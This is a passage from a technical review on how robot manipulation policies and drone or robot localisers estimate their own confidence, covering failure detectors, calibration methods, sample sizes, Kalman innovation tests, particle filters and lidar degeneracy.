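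The classifier needs failed runs to learn from. Each training run is labelled only as a success or a failure, so nobody has to mark when it went wrong. Training therefore treats a failed run as a failure from its first step, which pushes the classifier to find early signs of failure but may also teach it to recognise tasks that usually fail. To guard against this, *SAFE* also tests the classifier on tasks that were not used in training. The simulator ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing run continue to the time limit, so a detector that merely counted seconds would look perfect. For each task, the evaluation therefore scored every run only up to the length of the shortest one.

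The table gives the AUROC on unseen tasks in simulation for *SAFE* and some of the alternatives. The token row uses the score based on the least probable token in each movement, which did best on average among the four token scores. The internal distance method compares the current activations with stored ones from past successes and failures, without a trained classifier.

| Score | OpenVLA, household tasks | π0-FAST, household tasks | π0, household tasks | π0, other tasks | Average |
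|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.54 | 0.69 | not available | not available | 0.62 |
| Spread of ten sampled movements | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| STAC with ten samples | not available | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Internal distance | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| *SAFE*, simplest version | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

The averages cover different sets of policies, so the individual columns are more informative. Token probability is barely better than chance for OpenVLA, the policy it suits best. STAC ranges from excellent to useless, although it was run with ten samples here, far fewer than the 256 in its original design. *SAFE* is the most consistent, but it comes first in only two of the four columns.

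Results on a real robot were much weaker. The experiment used 13 tasks, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each, and held out three tasks for testing. No method scored above 0.64 on the unseen tasks. *SAFE* attributes this to greater variety among the real tasks, which left their failures with less in common. A stockroom that trained the classifier on its own items would probably score above 0.64, but it would first have to collect a few hundred failed grasps.

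*SAFE* also reports two simulated examples on unseen tasks in which the gripper missed the object, the policy went on to the placing movement anyway, and the score then crossed its threshold. In a real run, the alarm came after the object had slipped out of the gripper. For the missed box, these examples suggest an alarm sometime after 5 seconds, while the arm lifts or the robot drives off. That would be early enough to avoid the trip to the packing table but too late to prevent the missed grasp.

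The raw score is not a probability of failure. The simplest version adds up its outputs over the run, so the score keeps growing. The other version stays between 0 and 1, but its training gives failures and successes equal weight, however rare failures are. If one grasp in ten fails, a score of 0.8 from an otherwise accurate classifier would mean a failure chance of about 31%.

### Checking the assumptions behind a planner

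The methods so far suit learned policies. Hand-programmed software offers another source of evidence, because its designers know which assumptions must hold for it to work. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) builds a confidence figure from those assumptions. It reports tests in two simulated navigation tasks and on a real arm that had 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks on a table.

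Their method starts with a list of the assumptions the block-arranging software makes, for example that the camera image is up to date, that nine blocks are visible, that nothing moves except what the robot moves, and that the gripper works. The team wrote a small check for nearly every assumption. They added progress checks, such as the time since the robot last finished moving a block, to catch problems that nobody had thought to list. The results of all the checks at one moment form a row of numbers.

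The software then searches past runs for the moments with the most similar rows. For each one, it calculates how long the rest of the job took relative to the plan. Suppose 100 seconds have passed and six moves remain, each planned to take 9 seconds, for a total of 54 seconds. After five similar past moments, the rest of the job took 1.1, 1.3, 2, 4 and 5 times as long as planned, so the current job would finish at 159, 170, 208, 316 or 370 seconds. Three of the five times are within the limit, so with equal weights the confidence is 0.60. The real method gives closer matches more weight.

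This figure is a probability by construction, and an engineer can explain it by looking at which checks failed. In the four simulated mazes, the rate of violated assumptions correlated with the time the robot needed, with coefficients between 0.78 and 0.89. However, someone has to write and maintain the checks for each robot, and past runs have to include some that went wrong. The team made 30 training runs with the real arm and deliberately altered the camera settings in 20 of them.

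Some assumptions are also hard to check. Cao and colleagues did not check camera calibration on the real arm because they found calibration errors too difficult to detect in real time. The drift described in the ROS forum thread would therefore show up only in the progress checks, after some failed grasps.

For the stockroom box, an engineer could add the docking offset to the checks. Before the arm moves, the software would look up past grasps that started about 3 cm to the side. If 60% of them succeeded, the robot would report 0.60 in time to dock again. After the miss, a check on the gripper's weight sensor would fail and the figure would drop again. Of the five, this gives the earliest useful warning, but only because someone thought to include the docking offset.

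### From a whole run to one sub-task

Most of these scores cover a whole run, but a task chain needs a score for each sub-task. STAC's total and the cumulative version of *SAFE* both include trouble from earlier sub-tasks. If the robot hesitated while docking, the total would already be high when the grasp began, and the software would log the problem under the grasp. The software should therefore restart the total at each handoff and compare it with past attempts at the same sub-task. Restarting makes failures in short sub-tasks harder to detect, because a 4-second reach contains only a few replanning steps and the total has little time to rise above its normal range.

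Training labels also have to be specific to the sub-task. A classifier trained on the outcome of whole chains would learn to predict whether the item arrives, so a low score during docking might reflect a difficult item on the shelf rather than a bad dock. To get a confidence figure for docking, the engineer has to train the classifier on the results of the dock's own end check. Assumption checks are the easiest to adapt to sub-tasks, because a sub-task's start condition is already a list of assumptions.

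### Should the policy report on itself?

Researchers disagree about whether confidence should come from the policy or from a separate monitor. The best reason to use the policy is that it contains the most relevant evidence. Its activations reflect both what the robot sees and what it is about to do, and the classifier in *SAFE* could use them to detect failures on tasks absent from its training data. Token probabilities are available before the robot moves, for any task the policy attempts. An outside monitor has to learn separately which unfamiliar situations the policy can handle. The detectors that raised alarms on every successful run with an unfamiliar box had not learned this.

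However, a policy can assign high confidence to its next movement while failing at the task. Zollo and Zemel, who proposed the token-based confidence figure as a baseline, acknowledge this limitation. It affects the failures that matter most, where the robot proceeds smoothly with an empty gripper. Agia's dissertation argues for improving reliability through mechanisms around the policy, and results from Sentinel support this approach. When the policy failed in a consistent way, adding a model that analyzed the video raised the share of failures caught from 44% to 93%.

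Several separate monitors still depend on the policy. STAC and FIPER both use plans sampled from it, and FIPER also reuses the part of the network that processes images. If the calibration between camera and arm drifts by 2 cm, the gripper closes beside the box, but the image still looks normal, the sampled plans agree and the activations may look like those of a good grasp. Separate software that relied on the same evidence would not help, but a weight sensor would, and a second camera that shows the gripper might.

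For the stockroom, the more convincing approach is to use the policy's own signals until the gripper closes, then use the independent end check to determine whether the grasp succeeded. A high confidence figure with a failed check is one of the most useful log entries because it marks a failure that the policy's own signals could not reveal.

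## Are these confidence figures calibrated?

VLAs' raw confidence figures are mostly not calibrated, and the size and direction of the error vary with the policy and the task. Engineers can improve the figures by fitting them to recorded successes and failures. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulated runs of short tasks, and the few results from real robots are mixed.

### Token probabilities before and during a run

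Zollo and Zemel tested four VLAs that output tokens: OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA. They ran each one on four suites of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks such as moving a bowl onto a plate. They also ran two compressed versions of OpenVLA on three suites each, for a total of 22 model-suite pairs. Each pair had 500 trials (ten tasks with 50 starting arrangements each). The confidence figure was the average token probability before the arm first moved.

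The table lists five of the 22 pairs to show the range. The last column gives the Brier score a robot would get by reporting the suite's overall success rate before every attempt. That score equals the success rate times the failure rate.

| Model and suite | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, varied objects | 0.936 | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
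| OpenVLA, varied objects | 0.880 | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| UniVLA, varied positions | 0.972 | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
| NORA, varied objects | 0.960 | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 0.532 | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |

Some of the confidence figures were too high and others too low. On the long tasks, OpenVLA succeeded about half the time, but its average confidence was probably just over 0.9. NORA's figures were too low, because it succeeded 96% of the time and its 21-point error therefore can't be overconfidence.

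The constant, which is the suite's success rate, has a lower Brier score than the token probability in all 22 pairs. The comparison slightly favours the constant, because the success rate is known only after the trials, but a team checking calibration has to run them anyway. Zollo and Zemel tried a similar control, replacing every confidence figure with the average for its pair, and the Brier score generally changed little. The token probability before the arm moves therefore carries little information about which attempts will fail.

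Zollo and Zemel computed the calibration error of OpenVLA and its 8-bit version at 100 points through the runs on three suites. The error fell sharply until about halfway, then levelled off or climbed back towards its starting value. UniVLA behaved similarly. The late rise comes at least partly from the models' high confidence after a failure, described earlier. It is a problem for task chains because the robot has to decide at the end of each sub-task whether to start the next one.

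The best moment to read the confidence figure is also hard to identify during a run, because the halfway mark depends on how long the run will last. A stockroom robot could instead rely on the typical duration of a grasp, reading the figure about two seconds into a reach that usually takes four. That would work for grasps that go to plan, but a robot that hesitates would take its reading too early.

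### Rephrased instructions and Platt scaling

One correction averages the confidence over the 20 rewordings of the instruction described earlier. It cut OpenVLA's ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on the suite with varied positions, from 0.060 to 0.036 with varied objects, and from 0.151 to 0.116 with varied goals. The ECE of the other three models, each tested on one suite, barely changed, and MolmoAct's rose slightly.

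Rewording an instruction can change the action a policy chooses. Given a reworded instruction, OpenVLA chose exactly the same first arm movement only 10 to 43% of the time, depending on the suite, although the movements usually differed only slightly. Averaging confidence across several wordings needs no record of past outcomes, but it can't correct an error that all the wordings share.

Platt scaling does use past outcomes. It fits an S-shaped curve that converts a raw score $c$ into a probability:

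$$g(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha c + \beta)}}$$

The software chooses the slope $\alpha$ and the offset $\beta$ that make a set of recorded successes and failures most likely. For example, with $\alpha = 10$ and $\beta = -7.5$, a raw figure of 0.95 becomes 0.88 and one of 0.80 becomes 0.62. This rescaling does not change the robot's movements, and if the slope is positive, it does not change the order of the scores or the AUROC either.

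A single curve treats all seven dimensions of a movement alike. Zollo and Zemel found that the ECE differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions, and the worst dimension varied from one setting to another. They suggest that uneven training data may contribute, since nearly every demonstration opens or closes the gripper but few turn the wrist far. Their alternative fits a separate curve to each dimension $d$ and averages the results:

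$$\tilde{c}_t = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{d=1}^{7} g_d\!\left(\max_k p_{t,k}^{(d)}\right)$$

In the missed grasp, separate curves could stop the gripper's 0.99 from masking the low position probabilities. If the gripper's figure is about 0.99 in both good and bad grasps, its curve will give roughly the average success rate, and the position curves can be steep enough to pull the total down. Separate curves can also change the order of the attempts, so they may improve discrimination too.

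The team fitted the curves on 100 trials and tested them on the other 400, repeating this for 1,000 random splits. Separate curves consistently had a lower ECE than a single curve, by almost 20% in some cases. The fitting and test trials came from the same ten tasks, which is the easiest version of the problem.

### Retraining the policy on outcomes

Platt scaling can't help if the raw figure ranks failures no better than chance. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) examined this problem with OpenVLA on LIBERO's ten long tasks, the suite with the 0.381 error in the table above. The confidence figure was the probability of the least certain movement dimension. Its AUROC, averaged over readings at steps 130 and 260 of runs that can last 520 steps, was 0.4485. A value below 0.5 means that failed runs tended to have higher confidence than successful ones, though with 42 failures among 100 test runs, a signal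 unrelated to the outcome could easily score 0.45.

Godwin then retrained part of the policy itself. The training software pairs a moment from a successful run with one from a failed run of the same task, at nearly the same fraction of the way through. Confidence should be at least 0.2 higher in the successful run, and the penalty is the square of any shortfall. If confidence is 0.85 in the successful run and 0.80 in the failed one, the shortfall is 0.15 and the penalty is 0.0225. The training set had 11,378 such pairs.

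Retraining raised the AUROC to 0.739, averaged over three repetitions. Part of the gain comes from summarising confidence as the average over all seven dimensions, but the least certain dimension alone also reached 0.733. The policy succeeded slightly less often after retraining, in 58, 54 and 53 of the 100 test runs across the three repetitions, compared with 58 before. This average drop of three points could be chance. Another plausible explanation, which Godwin did not test, is that failed runs may contain good early movements, and the training lowers the policy's confidence in those too.

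A much simpler method did nearly as well. Godwin trained a linear readout, a weighted sum of the policy's internal activations, on the same outcomes without changing the policy. It scored 0.644, which is 0.096 below the retrained policy. The 95% interval for that gap is -0.011 to 0.202, so the advantage of retraining is not established. On the 50 runs set aside for choosing between versions, the readout scored higher, at 0.703 against 0.630. A stockroom would do better to start with the readout, because it can't make the robot worse at grasping.

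Godwin tested only how well the confidence figures rank failures. The required gap of 0.2 is a training setting, so a figure of 0.85 from the retrained policy does not mean an 85% chance of success. Someone would still have to fit a calibration curve to convert the figures into probabilities.

### Learning from the next step

The classifier in *SAFE* learns only from the final outcome of each run. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, train a predictor with a different target. The predictor $f$ reads the history $h_t$ of the run up to step $t$ and outputs a probability of success. At every step except the last, training moves this probability towards the predictor's own figure one step later. At the last step $T$, it moves the probability towards the outcome $y$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The penalty at each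 step is:

$$\ell_t = \begin{cases} \left(f(h_t) - f(h_{t+1})\right)^2 & t < T \\ \left(f(h_T) - y\right)^2 & t = T \end{cases}$$

The later figure comes from an older copy of the predictor, which the software updates only occasionally because training can become unstable if the target changes with every adjustment. The rule comes from reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error and need to estimate how well things will turn out from a given point. The team proves that the predictor with the lowest expected Brier score at each step is exactly that estimate.

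Suppose the stockroom has recorded only two grasps that began from a dock 3 cm off centre. Both reached a position with the gripper correctly around the box, but one then dropped it. Training on final outcomes would put the chance of success from that dock at about 0.50. But if 95 of the 100 recorded attempts that passed through the later position succeeded, the temporal-difference rule moves the estimate for the dock towards 0.95, because it also uses evidence from runs that began elsewhere. That estimate is too high if the off-centre dock causes a weaker grip that doesn't show up in the predictor's inputs, because the attempts then only look alike.

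The team compared the two kinds of training on simulated runs and on recordings of real robots, including those used for *SAFE*'s real-robot results. The table shows results for a small network whose only input is the token probabilities, tested on tasks left out of training. About half the runs in each dataset succeeded, so a constant confidence of 0.5 would have a Brier score of about 0.25.

| Data | AUROC, average token probability | AUROC, trained on final outcomes | AUROC, temporal difference | Brier score, trained on final outcomes | Brier score, temporal difference |
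|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated long tasks | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.206 | 0.197 |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.344 | 0.192 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.243 | 0.228 |

The average token probability ranks runs no better than chance in any of the three rows, which agrees with Godwin's result. A network trained on outcomes extracts useful information from the same probabilities, mostly because it can learn which patterns over time matter. Most of the gain in AUROC comes from training on outcomes. The temporal-difference rule adds a smaller gain, often within the variation between random splits of the tasks, but its effect on the Brier score is more consistent.

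The WidowX row is the best real-robot evidence for calibration in these studies. The network did worse than the constant when trained on final outcomes, but clearly better when trained with the temporal-difference rule. With that rule, a version that read the policy's internal activations reached 0.153. On the Franka arm, the best version reached only 0.215, so its figures were not much more useful than a fixed 50%. The rule also lowered the AUROC on new tasks in all six of the team's datasets when applied to a simpler network that looks at a single moment and has no memory.

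### Scoring how familiar a situation is

All these methods learn from failures, which are hard to collect on a real robot. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) needs fewer of them because it works in two stages. The first uses only successful demonstrations to produce a raw score for how unfamiliar the current situation is. The second applies ordinary Platt scaling to that score, using a small set of labelled successes and failures.

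To compute the score, the software flips 64 virtual coins for each moment in each demonstration, recording each result as +1 or -1, and a small network learns to predict these values from the VLA's internal features. Since the values are random, the network can only memorise them. If a situation appears once, the network can reproduce its 64 values exactly. If it appears $n$ times with different random values, the best single prediction is their average, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The average square of the network's outputs is expected to be $1/n$, which is 1 for a situation seen once and 0.01 for one seen a hundred times. A high average square during a run therefore means that the successful demonstrations rarely contained similar situations.

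The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp and a bad sign after the lift. The software takes the average or the highest score so far and converts it into a probability with Platt scaling. This method doesn't need token probabilities, so it works for policies that output continuous movements, such as π0.5, the successor to π0.

For π0.5, the team fitted the curve on 50 runs of each simulated suite and tested it on the other 450. The table gives averages over three suites, using the confidence from halfway through each run.

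| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant set to the average success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| Linear classifier on internal features | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| Familiarity score with Platt scaling | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

The constant has the lowest ECE but, like signal B in the grasping example, can't identify a single failure.

The 0.876 is probably too optimistic. Huang and colleagues defined halfway in a successful run by the moment of first success, which nobody knows in advance, and they acknowledge that the results are retrospective. Failed runs usually last longer, so half of a failed run covers more steps. The highest score tends to rise with the number of steps, and a late step number may itself look unfamiliar. Some of the separation between failed and successful runs may therefore come from run length. *SAFE*'s evaluation avoided this by cutting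 all runs of a task to the same length.

Results from before the first movement don't have this problem, but they are much weaker. The average Brier score for π0.5 was 0.082, slightly worse than the score of about 0.079 from always predicting each suite's success rate. One halfway result also looks too good. For a version of OpenVLA on the suite with varied goals, the Brier score fell from 0.089 before the run to 0.007 halfway through, which would mean almost perfect prediction with half the task left.

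Huang and colleagues then tested π0.5 on two extensions of LIBERO that change features such as the objects, the camera position and the lighting. Its average success rate dropped from 91% to 67% in one and 54% in the other, but the Brier scores halfway through were only 0.025 and 0.041. The timing problem probably affects these scores too. The team also refitted the Platt curve for each changed suite with new labelled runs, so the experiment shows that the familiarity score can be recalibrated after a change, but not how wrong the old curve would have been.

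The team ran 151 attempts at three tasks on a real Franka arm. A constant set to each task's success rate is a simple baseline.

| Real task | Successes | Brier score, familiarity score | Brier score, constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Duck into cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The constant is better on all three, though the gap for the duck is tiny and the constant was set with hindsight. Huang and colleagues conclude that the signal remains informative on real robots, but these scores don't support that. The signal may still rank failures well, which would be enough for alarms, but they report no AUROC for the real runs. In simulation, they found some benefit from handing control to an expert when confidence was low.

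### How many attempts a check needs

Suppose a robot reports 0.95 before a grasp and an engineer wants to know whether the true success rate at that figure is within 2 points of it. For a reported probability $p$ and a margin $m$, a 95% interval needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

attempts. With $p = 0.95$ and $m = 0.02$, that is about 456, and only about 23 of them would be failures. Lower figures need more attempts, about 1,540 at 0.80 and 2,300 at 0.60. A margin of 5 points is much cheaper, at about 73 attempts for 0.95 and 369 for 0.60.

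Testing one sub-task at one confidence level with 456 attempts takes about 15 hours if a person needs two minutes to run each attempt and put the object back. At that pace, the 11,000 trials that Zollo and Zemel ran in simulation would take more than 360 hours. They used simulation for this reason, and they point out that it leaves out sensor noise, delays and hardware faults.

Small samples also inflate the ECE, because chance gaps between confidence and success count as error in either direction. If a signal is perfectly calibrated, the success rate is 88%, and 500 attempts are sorted into 12 groups of about 42, chance alone would produce an ECE of about 0.04 unless the software corrects for it. With 50 attempts in five groups, it would be closer to 0.08. An ECE of 0.05 for the duck task, based on 53 attempts, is therefore weak evidence of good calibration.

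A working robot collects the same data as part of its job, if it records the outcomes. A stockroom robot that makes 40 grasps an hour needs about 11 hours to make 456. Low confidence figures take longer to check because they are rarer. If one grasp in ten gets a figure of about 0.60, checking that figure to within 5 points takes about 3,700 grasps, or 92 hours of work. Twenty robots could collect that data in one shift, provided they run the same software versions, have similar cameras and handle similar items.

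Alarms, like other interventions, can spoil this data. If the robot stops whenever its confidence in a grasp falls below 0.70, there are no outcomes to check the lower confidence figures against. The operator could let a small random share of those grasps continue where a failure would do little harm, such as when the robot is picking up a cardboard box.

### From short tasks to links in a chain

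A typical task in these tests is to put a can in a basket, starting from a tidy scene that the simulator resets each time. The longest LIBERO tasks involve placing two objects, but the simulator gives only one outcome for the whole run. None of the four studies compared confidence with the outcomes of individual sub-tasks, or tested it on sub-tasks that start from the state an earlier one left.

Small errors also add up over a chain, so a figure that looks well calibrated for one sub-task can still mislead someone planning a whole order. Suppose a robot reports 0.95 for each of six sub-tasks, but each succeeds 92% of the time. Multiplying the reported figures gives the chain a 74% chance of success, but the true chance is 61%. This error of 3 points per sub-task is smaller than the lowest ECE in Zollo and Zemel's 22 pairs, 0.046.

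The short tasks resemble single links in a task chain in length and content, so the calibration methods may well carry over, but an engineer can't assume that the fitted curves will. Each sub-task needs its own curve, because a raw score of 0.80 may be normal for a good grasp but worryingly low for a drive along an empty aisle.

### New conditions

A confidence figure learned from outcomes depends on the conditions in which those outcomes occurred. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a predictor on OpenVLA's simulated runs and applied it unchanged to OpenVLA on the real WidowX arm. Its AUROC was 0.54, close to chance, and its Brier score was 0.413, far worse than a constant prediction would score. The same kind of predictor trained on WidowX runs had an AUROC of 0.73 and a Brier score of 0.192 on that arm. Performance fell less when only the task changed. On the Franka arm, the best predictor's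 AUROC fell from 0.80 on familiar tasks to 0.68 on new ones.

A milder change can leave the ranking intact and still spoil the calibration. Suppose the engineer fits the stockroom's curve while nine grasps in ten succeed. A supplier then switches to slippery packaging, and only seven in ten succeed. If successful grasps still produce the same spread of scores, and failed ones do too, the AUROC stays the same, but a reported 0.90 now corresponds to a 0.70 chance of success and a reported 0.60 to a 0.28 chance. The engineer can correct this by shifting the offset $\beta$ to match the new success rate and keeping the slope. Estimating one success rate takes far fewer attempts than fitting a new predictor.

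This repair fails if the change alters what a bad grasp looks like to the robot. If the camera has moved, scores from good and bad grasps may overlap completely, and no curve will separate them. An engineer can check for this before refitting by computing the AUROC on recent logged outcomes. If the AUROC has not dropped, a new offset or curve should be enough. If it has fallen towards 0.5, the predictor needs new training data, including new failures, and until then the robot's end checks are the safer guide.

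## How does a robot or drone judge how well it knows its position?

A robot or drone repeatedly compares its position estimate with what its sensors measure. Its software can then calculate how reliable the estimate is, for example from the gap between the expected and measured positions or from the spread of a set of position guesses. These figures reveal noisy or missing sensor data fairly well. They are much less reliable when the data fit the wrong place, as when a stockroom robot matches its laser scan to the aisle next to the right one.

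### Predicted and measured positions

Most drones estimate their position with a Kalman filter, which also calculates a covariance, a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. The filter repeats two steps. First, it uses measured acceleration and rotation to predict where the drone is now, and the covariance grows because those measurements contain errors. Then it takes a reading from another sensor, such as a satellite receiver, and moves the estimate part of the way towards it, and the covariance shrinks. Engineers call the difference between the reading and the prediction the innovation.

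The autopilot PX4 tests each innovation before it uses the reading. For one direction, the test ratio is:

$$r = \frac{|z - \hat{z}|}{g\sqrt{P + R}}$$

Here $z$ is the reading, $\hat{z}$ is the prediction, $P$ is the variance of the prediction and $R$ is the variance of the sensor's noise. The square root is the expected spread of the innovation, and the gate $g$ is the number of standard deviations allowed. PX4 rejects a reading with a ratio above 1. The ratios should stay below 0.5 in normal flight, apart from occasional spikes. ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, which covers a similar filter in another open-source autopilot, describes values below 0.3 as typical for good sensors.

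PX4's source code lists a gate of 5 for height readings and a minimum noise of 0.5 m for satellite positions. The table applies both numbers to three invented satellite readings of a drone's sideways position.

| Reading | Standard deviation of the prediction | Innovation | Largest innovation allowed | Test ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reading | 0.3 m | 0.9 m | 2.9 m | 0.31 | accepted |
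| Sudden glitch | 0.3 m | 4.0 m | 2.9 m | 1.37 | rejected |
| Same glitch after a satellite outage | 2.0 m | 4.0 m | 10.3 m | 0.39 | accepted |

The third result is statistically reasonable, because a 4 m gap is unremarkable if the prediction could easily be off by 2 m. But it means the test is least strict when the drone's position is most uncertain.

A slow drift can pass the test at any time. In the first row, the filter corrects its estimate by $P/(P+R)$, about a quarter, of each innovation. If the satellite position drifts by 2 cm per reading, the innovation settles at about 8 cm, and the test ratio stays below 0.03. At five readings a second, the estimate is nearly 6 m wrong after a minute. This simple filter tracks only the position of a hovering drone. PX4 also tests the receiver's speed reading, but the smallest noise listed in its code for that reading is 0.5 m/s, five times the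 drift's speed.

### From a failed test to a failsafe

According to PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*, the position-loss failsafe starts when the filter has gone too long without using any sensor that directly measures speed or horizontal position, or when a hovering drone's estimated horizontal error exceeds a threshold. Rejected readings alone do not trigger a failsafe, but while the filter rejects satellite readings and has no other source, its covariance grows until one of these conditions is met. During an automatic mission, the drone then tries to return home, lands if it can't, and descends if it has no position estimate at all. If a pilot is flying it in a mode that holds position, the drone switches to a mode that holds only altitude.

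ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* includes the log of a real flight in which interference, probably from a nearby radio tower, made the receiver report wrong positions and speeds. The drone switched to landing soon after the test ratios for both rose above the threshold of 0.8.

The time limit is necessary because the test ratios can look normal after data stops arriving. In a simulated flight in PX4's documentation, the receiver lost its signal at 73 seconds, and the satellite innovations froze at their last values. A monitor that checked only the test ratios would have missed the signal loss, so monitors should also check the age of the last reading.

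The filter should not reject readings forever, because its own estimate may be wrong. If readings fail the test for long enough, PX4 can reset its estimate to match them. With its default settings, it resets the horizontal position to the satellite data if it has no other source of position. A stricter mode, for places where satellite signals may be lost or faked, also prevents this reset if the filter has a source of speed, such as an airspeed sensor. After a reset to a faulty position, the innovations are small again and the ratios look normal, so the log should record every reset. PX4 also can't detect a faulty satellite position during startup, because it has no earlier estimate to compare it with.

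The ratios can also help diagnose faults. Vibration usually disturbs the vertical and horizontal ratios together. A wrong heading mainly disturbs the speed ratio, and only once the drone starts to move. An inspection drone could therefore take off with a wrong heading and normal ratios, and the problem would first appear in the log during the flight to the structure.

### The spread of a set of guesses

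A particle filter keeps many guesses of the position instead of one estimate with a covariance. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar (2026), in *Monte Carlo-Based Indoor UAV Localization in Dynamic Environments Using Only Four Onboard Range Sensors*, tested this on a small drone that measures its heading and the distance to the nearest obstacle in front, behind, to the left and to the right. In their simulations, the software keeps 100 guesses and moves each one as the drone moves. It then calculates where the four measured beams would end if each guess were correct. The software gives high weights to guesses whose beams end on walls in the map, copies them, and drops the poor ones.

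The average of the guesses is the position estimate, and their spread is the reported uncertainty:

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}$$

Here $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the guesses in the two horizontal directions. A small spread means that the guesses agree, but they can agree and still be wrong. If a person walks through a beam, guesses too close to a wall fit best, and the copying step concentrates the guesses there. In a simulated 10 by 10 m room with moving obstacles, a standard particle filter on a square flight path had an average error of 12.3 cm but reported a spread of 3.9 cm. Ignoring beams that were inconsistent with the map reduced the error to 5.3 cm, with a reported spread of 4.9 cm.

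Many particle filters can also add random position guesses to recover when the drone is lost. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar's software keeps a fast and a slow running average of how well the readings fit the guesses. If the fast average falls to 80% of the slow one, the software replaces 20% of the guesses with random positions from anywhere in the map. It never replaces more than 30%.

These few random guesses account for most of the spread. If 99 of 100 guesses sit within about 5 cm of one another near the centre of the 10 m room, one random guess raises the spread to about 40 cm on average. If 30 of the 100 are random, the spread is about 2.2 m. Random guesses also move the position estimate, because it is the average of all the guesses. If the drone is 4 m from the centre, 30 random guesses pull its estimate about 1.2 m towards the centre.

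A sudden jump in the spread therefore shows that the software has started searching, but the drone may not have been lost. When the team used injection without ignoring the obstructed beams, moving obstacles set off false searches. On the same square path, the average error rose to 73 cm and the spread to 131 cm. The large spread did reflect a real problem, although the search had caused much of it. On another path in that room, the spread was only 3.8 cm even though the error was 12.7 cm. Injection still helps when the drone is lost. In a simulated office, after the drone was suddenly moved to another place, the version with both features recovered in 2.9 seconds, compared with 16.9 seconds for the standard filter.

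Even that version can stay lost. It decides which beams to ignore by comparing them with the map at its last estimated position. If that position is badly wrong, it may ignore all four beams and have no readings left to trigger the search. The team's motion settings imply that the spread would grow to only about 14 cm in ten seconds, even if the drone were in the wrong room. The drone also can't measure its sideways position when only the front and back beams are left in a room with straight walls. In one such interval of less than a second, the error reached about 19 cm.

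In repetitive surroundings, a particle filter can settle on the wrong position even when every reading is accurate. *Reliable-loc* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes wide city streets lined with trees and flat facades, where the guesses tend to gather in the wrong area because one stretch looks much like the next. Likewise, if a stockroom has two identical aisles and all the guesses end up in the wrong one, their spread may be a few centimetres while the error is the distance between aisles.

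### Laser scans in a long corridor

Many ground robots carry a laser scanner that measures the distance to thousands of surrounding points. To find its position, the software shifts and turns the scan until it fits a stored map. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *SuperLoc*, use a common measure of the misfit, called the point-to-plane error:

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left( (\mathbf{R}\mathbf{p}_i + \mathbf{t} - \mathbf{q}_i) \cdot \mathbf{n}_i \right)^2$$

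Each scanned point $\mathbf{p}_i$ has a matching map point $\mathbf{q}_i$ on a surface whose perpendicular direction is $\mathbf{n}_i$. The software searches for the rotation $\mathbf{R}$ and shift $\mathbf{t}$ that give the smallest error. The remaining error, called the residual, is an obvious measure of quality because a poor fit usually means the position is wrong or the environment has changed.

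The residual is misleading in a corridor with smooth walls because the scan fits equally well at every position along it. The walls, floor and ceiling all run parallel to the corridor's length, so if the software slides the scan 5 m forward, every scanned point stays on its surface and the error does not change.

One way for a robot or drone to judge how well it knows its position is to measure how sharply the error rises when its software moves the scan away from the best match. Pritzl, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe the standard approach in *Degradation-Aware Cooperative Multi-Modal GNSS-Denied Localization Leveraging LiDAR-Based Robot Detections*. The software calculates an approximate Hessian, a matrix that describes this rise in every direction, and checks its smallest eigenvalue, which belongs to the direction with the gentlest rise. If that value is near zero, the scan does not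 fix the position in that direction. Zhao and colleagues object that this check comes too late to prevent a failed match and that each environment needs its own threshold.

SuperLoc, a method from Zhao and colleagues, runs a check before the match. It finds which of six movements (along or around each of the three axes) each matched point constrains most, then counts the points for each movement. The confidence for a movement is six times its share of the points, so an even split would give each a value of 1. If only 15 of 600 points mainly constrain forward movement, its confidence is 6 × 15/600 = 0.15. Zhao and colleagues found that a value below 0.2 usually meant the match was unreliable in that direction, and that the threshold rarely needed adjusting between environments. When confidence is low, SuperLoc gives more weight to another motion estimate in that direction.

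Tests of SuperLoc covered caves, a stairwell and long corridors. The measure was the share of the resulting map that lay more than 10 cm from a precise reference map. In one 617 m corridor run, that share was 3.55% with SuperLoc and 27.83% with the better of two existing methods. In a second run of 690 m, it was still 23.99% with SuperLoc, compared with 42.45%. Predicting the risk helps, but the robot then depends on the other motion estimate, which also accumulates errors.

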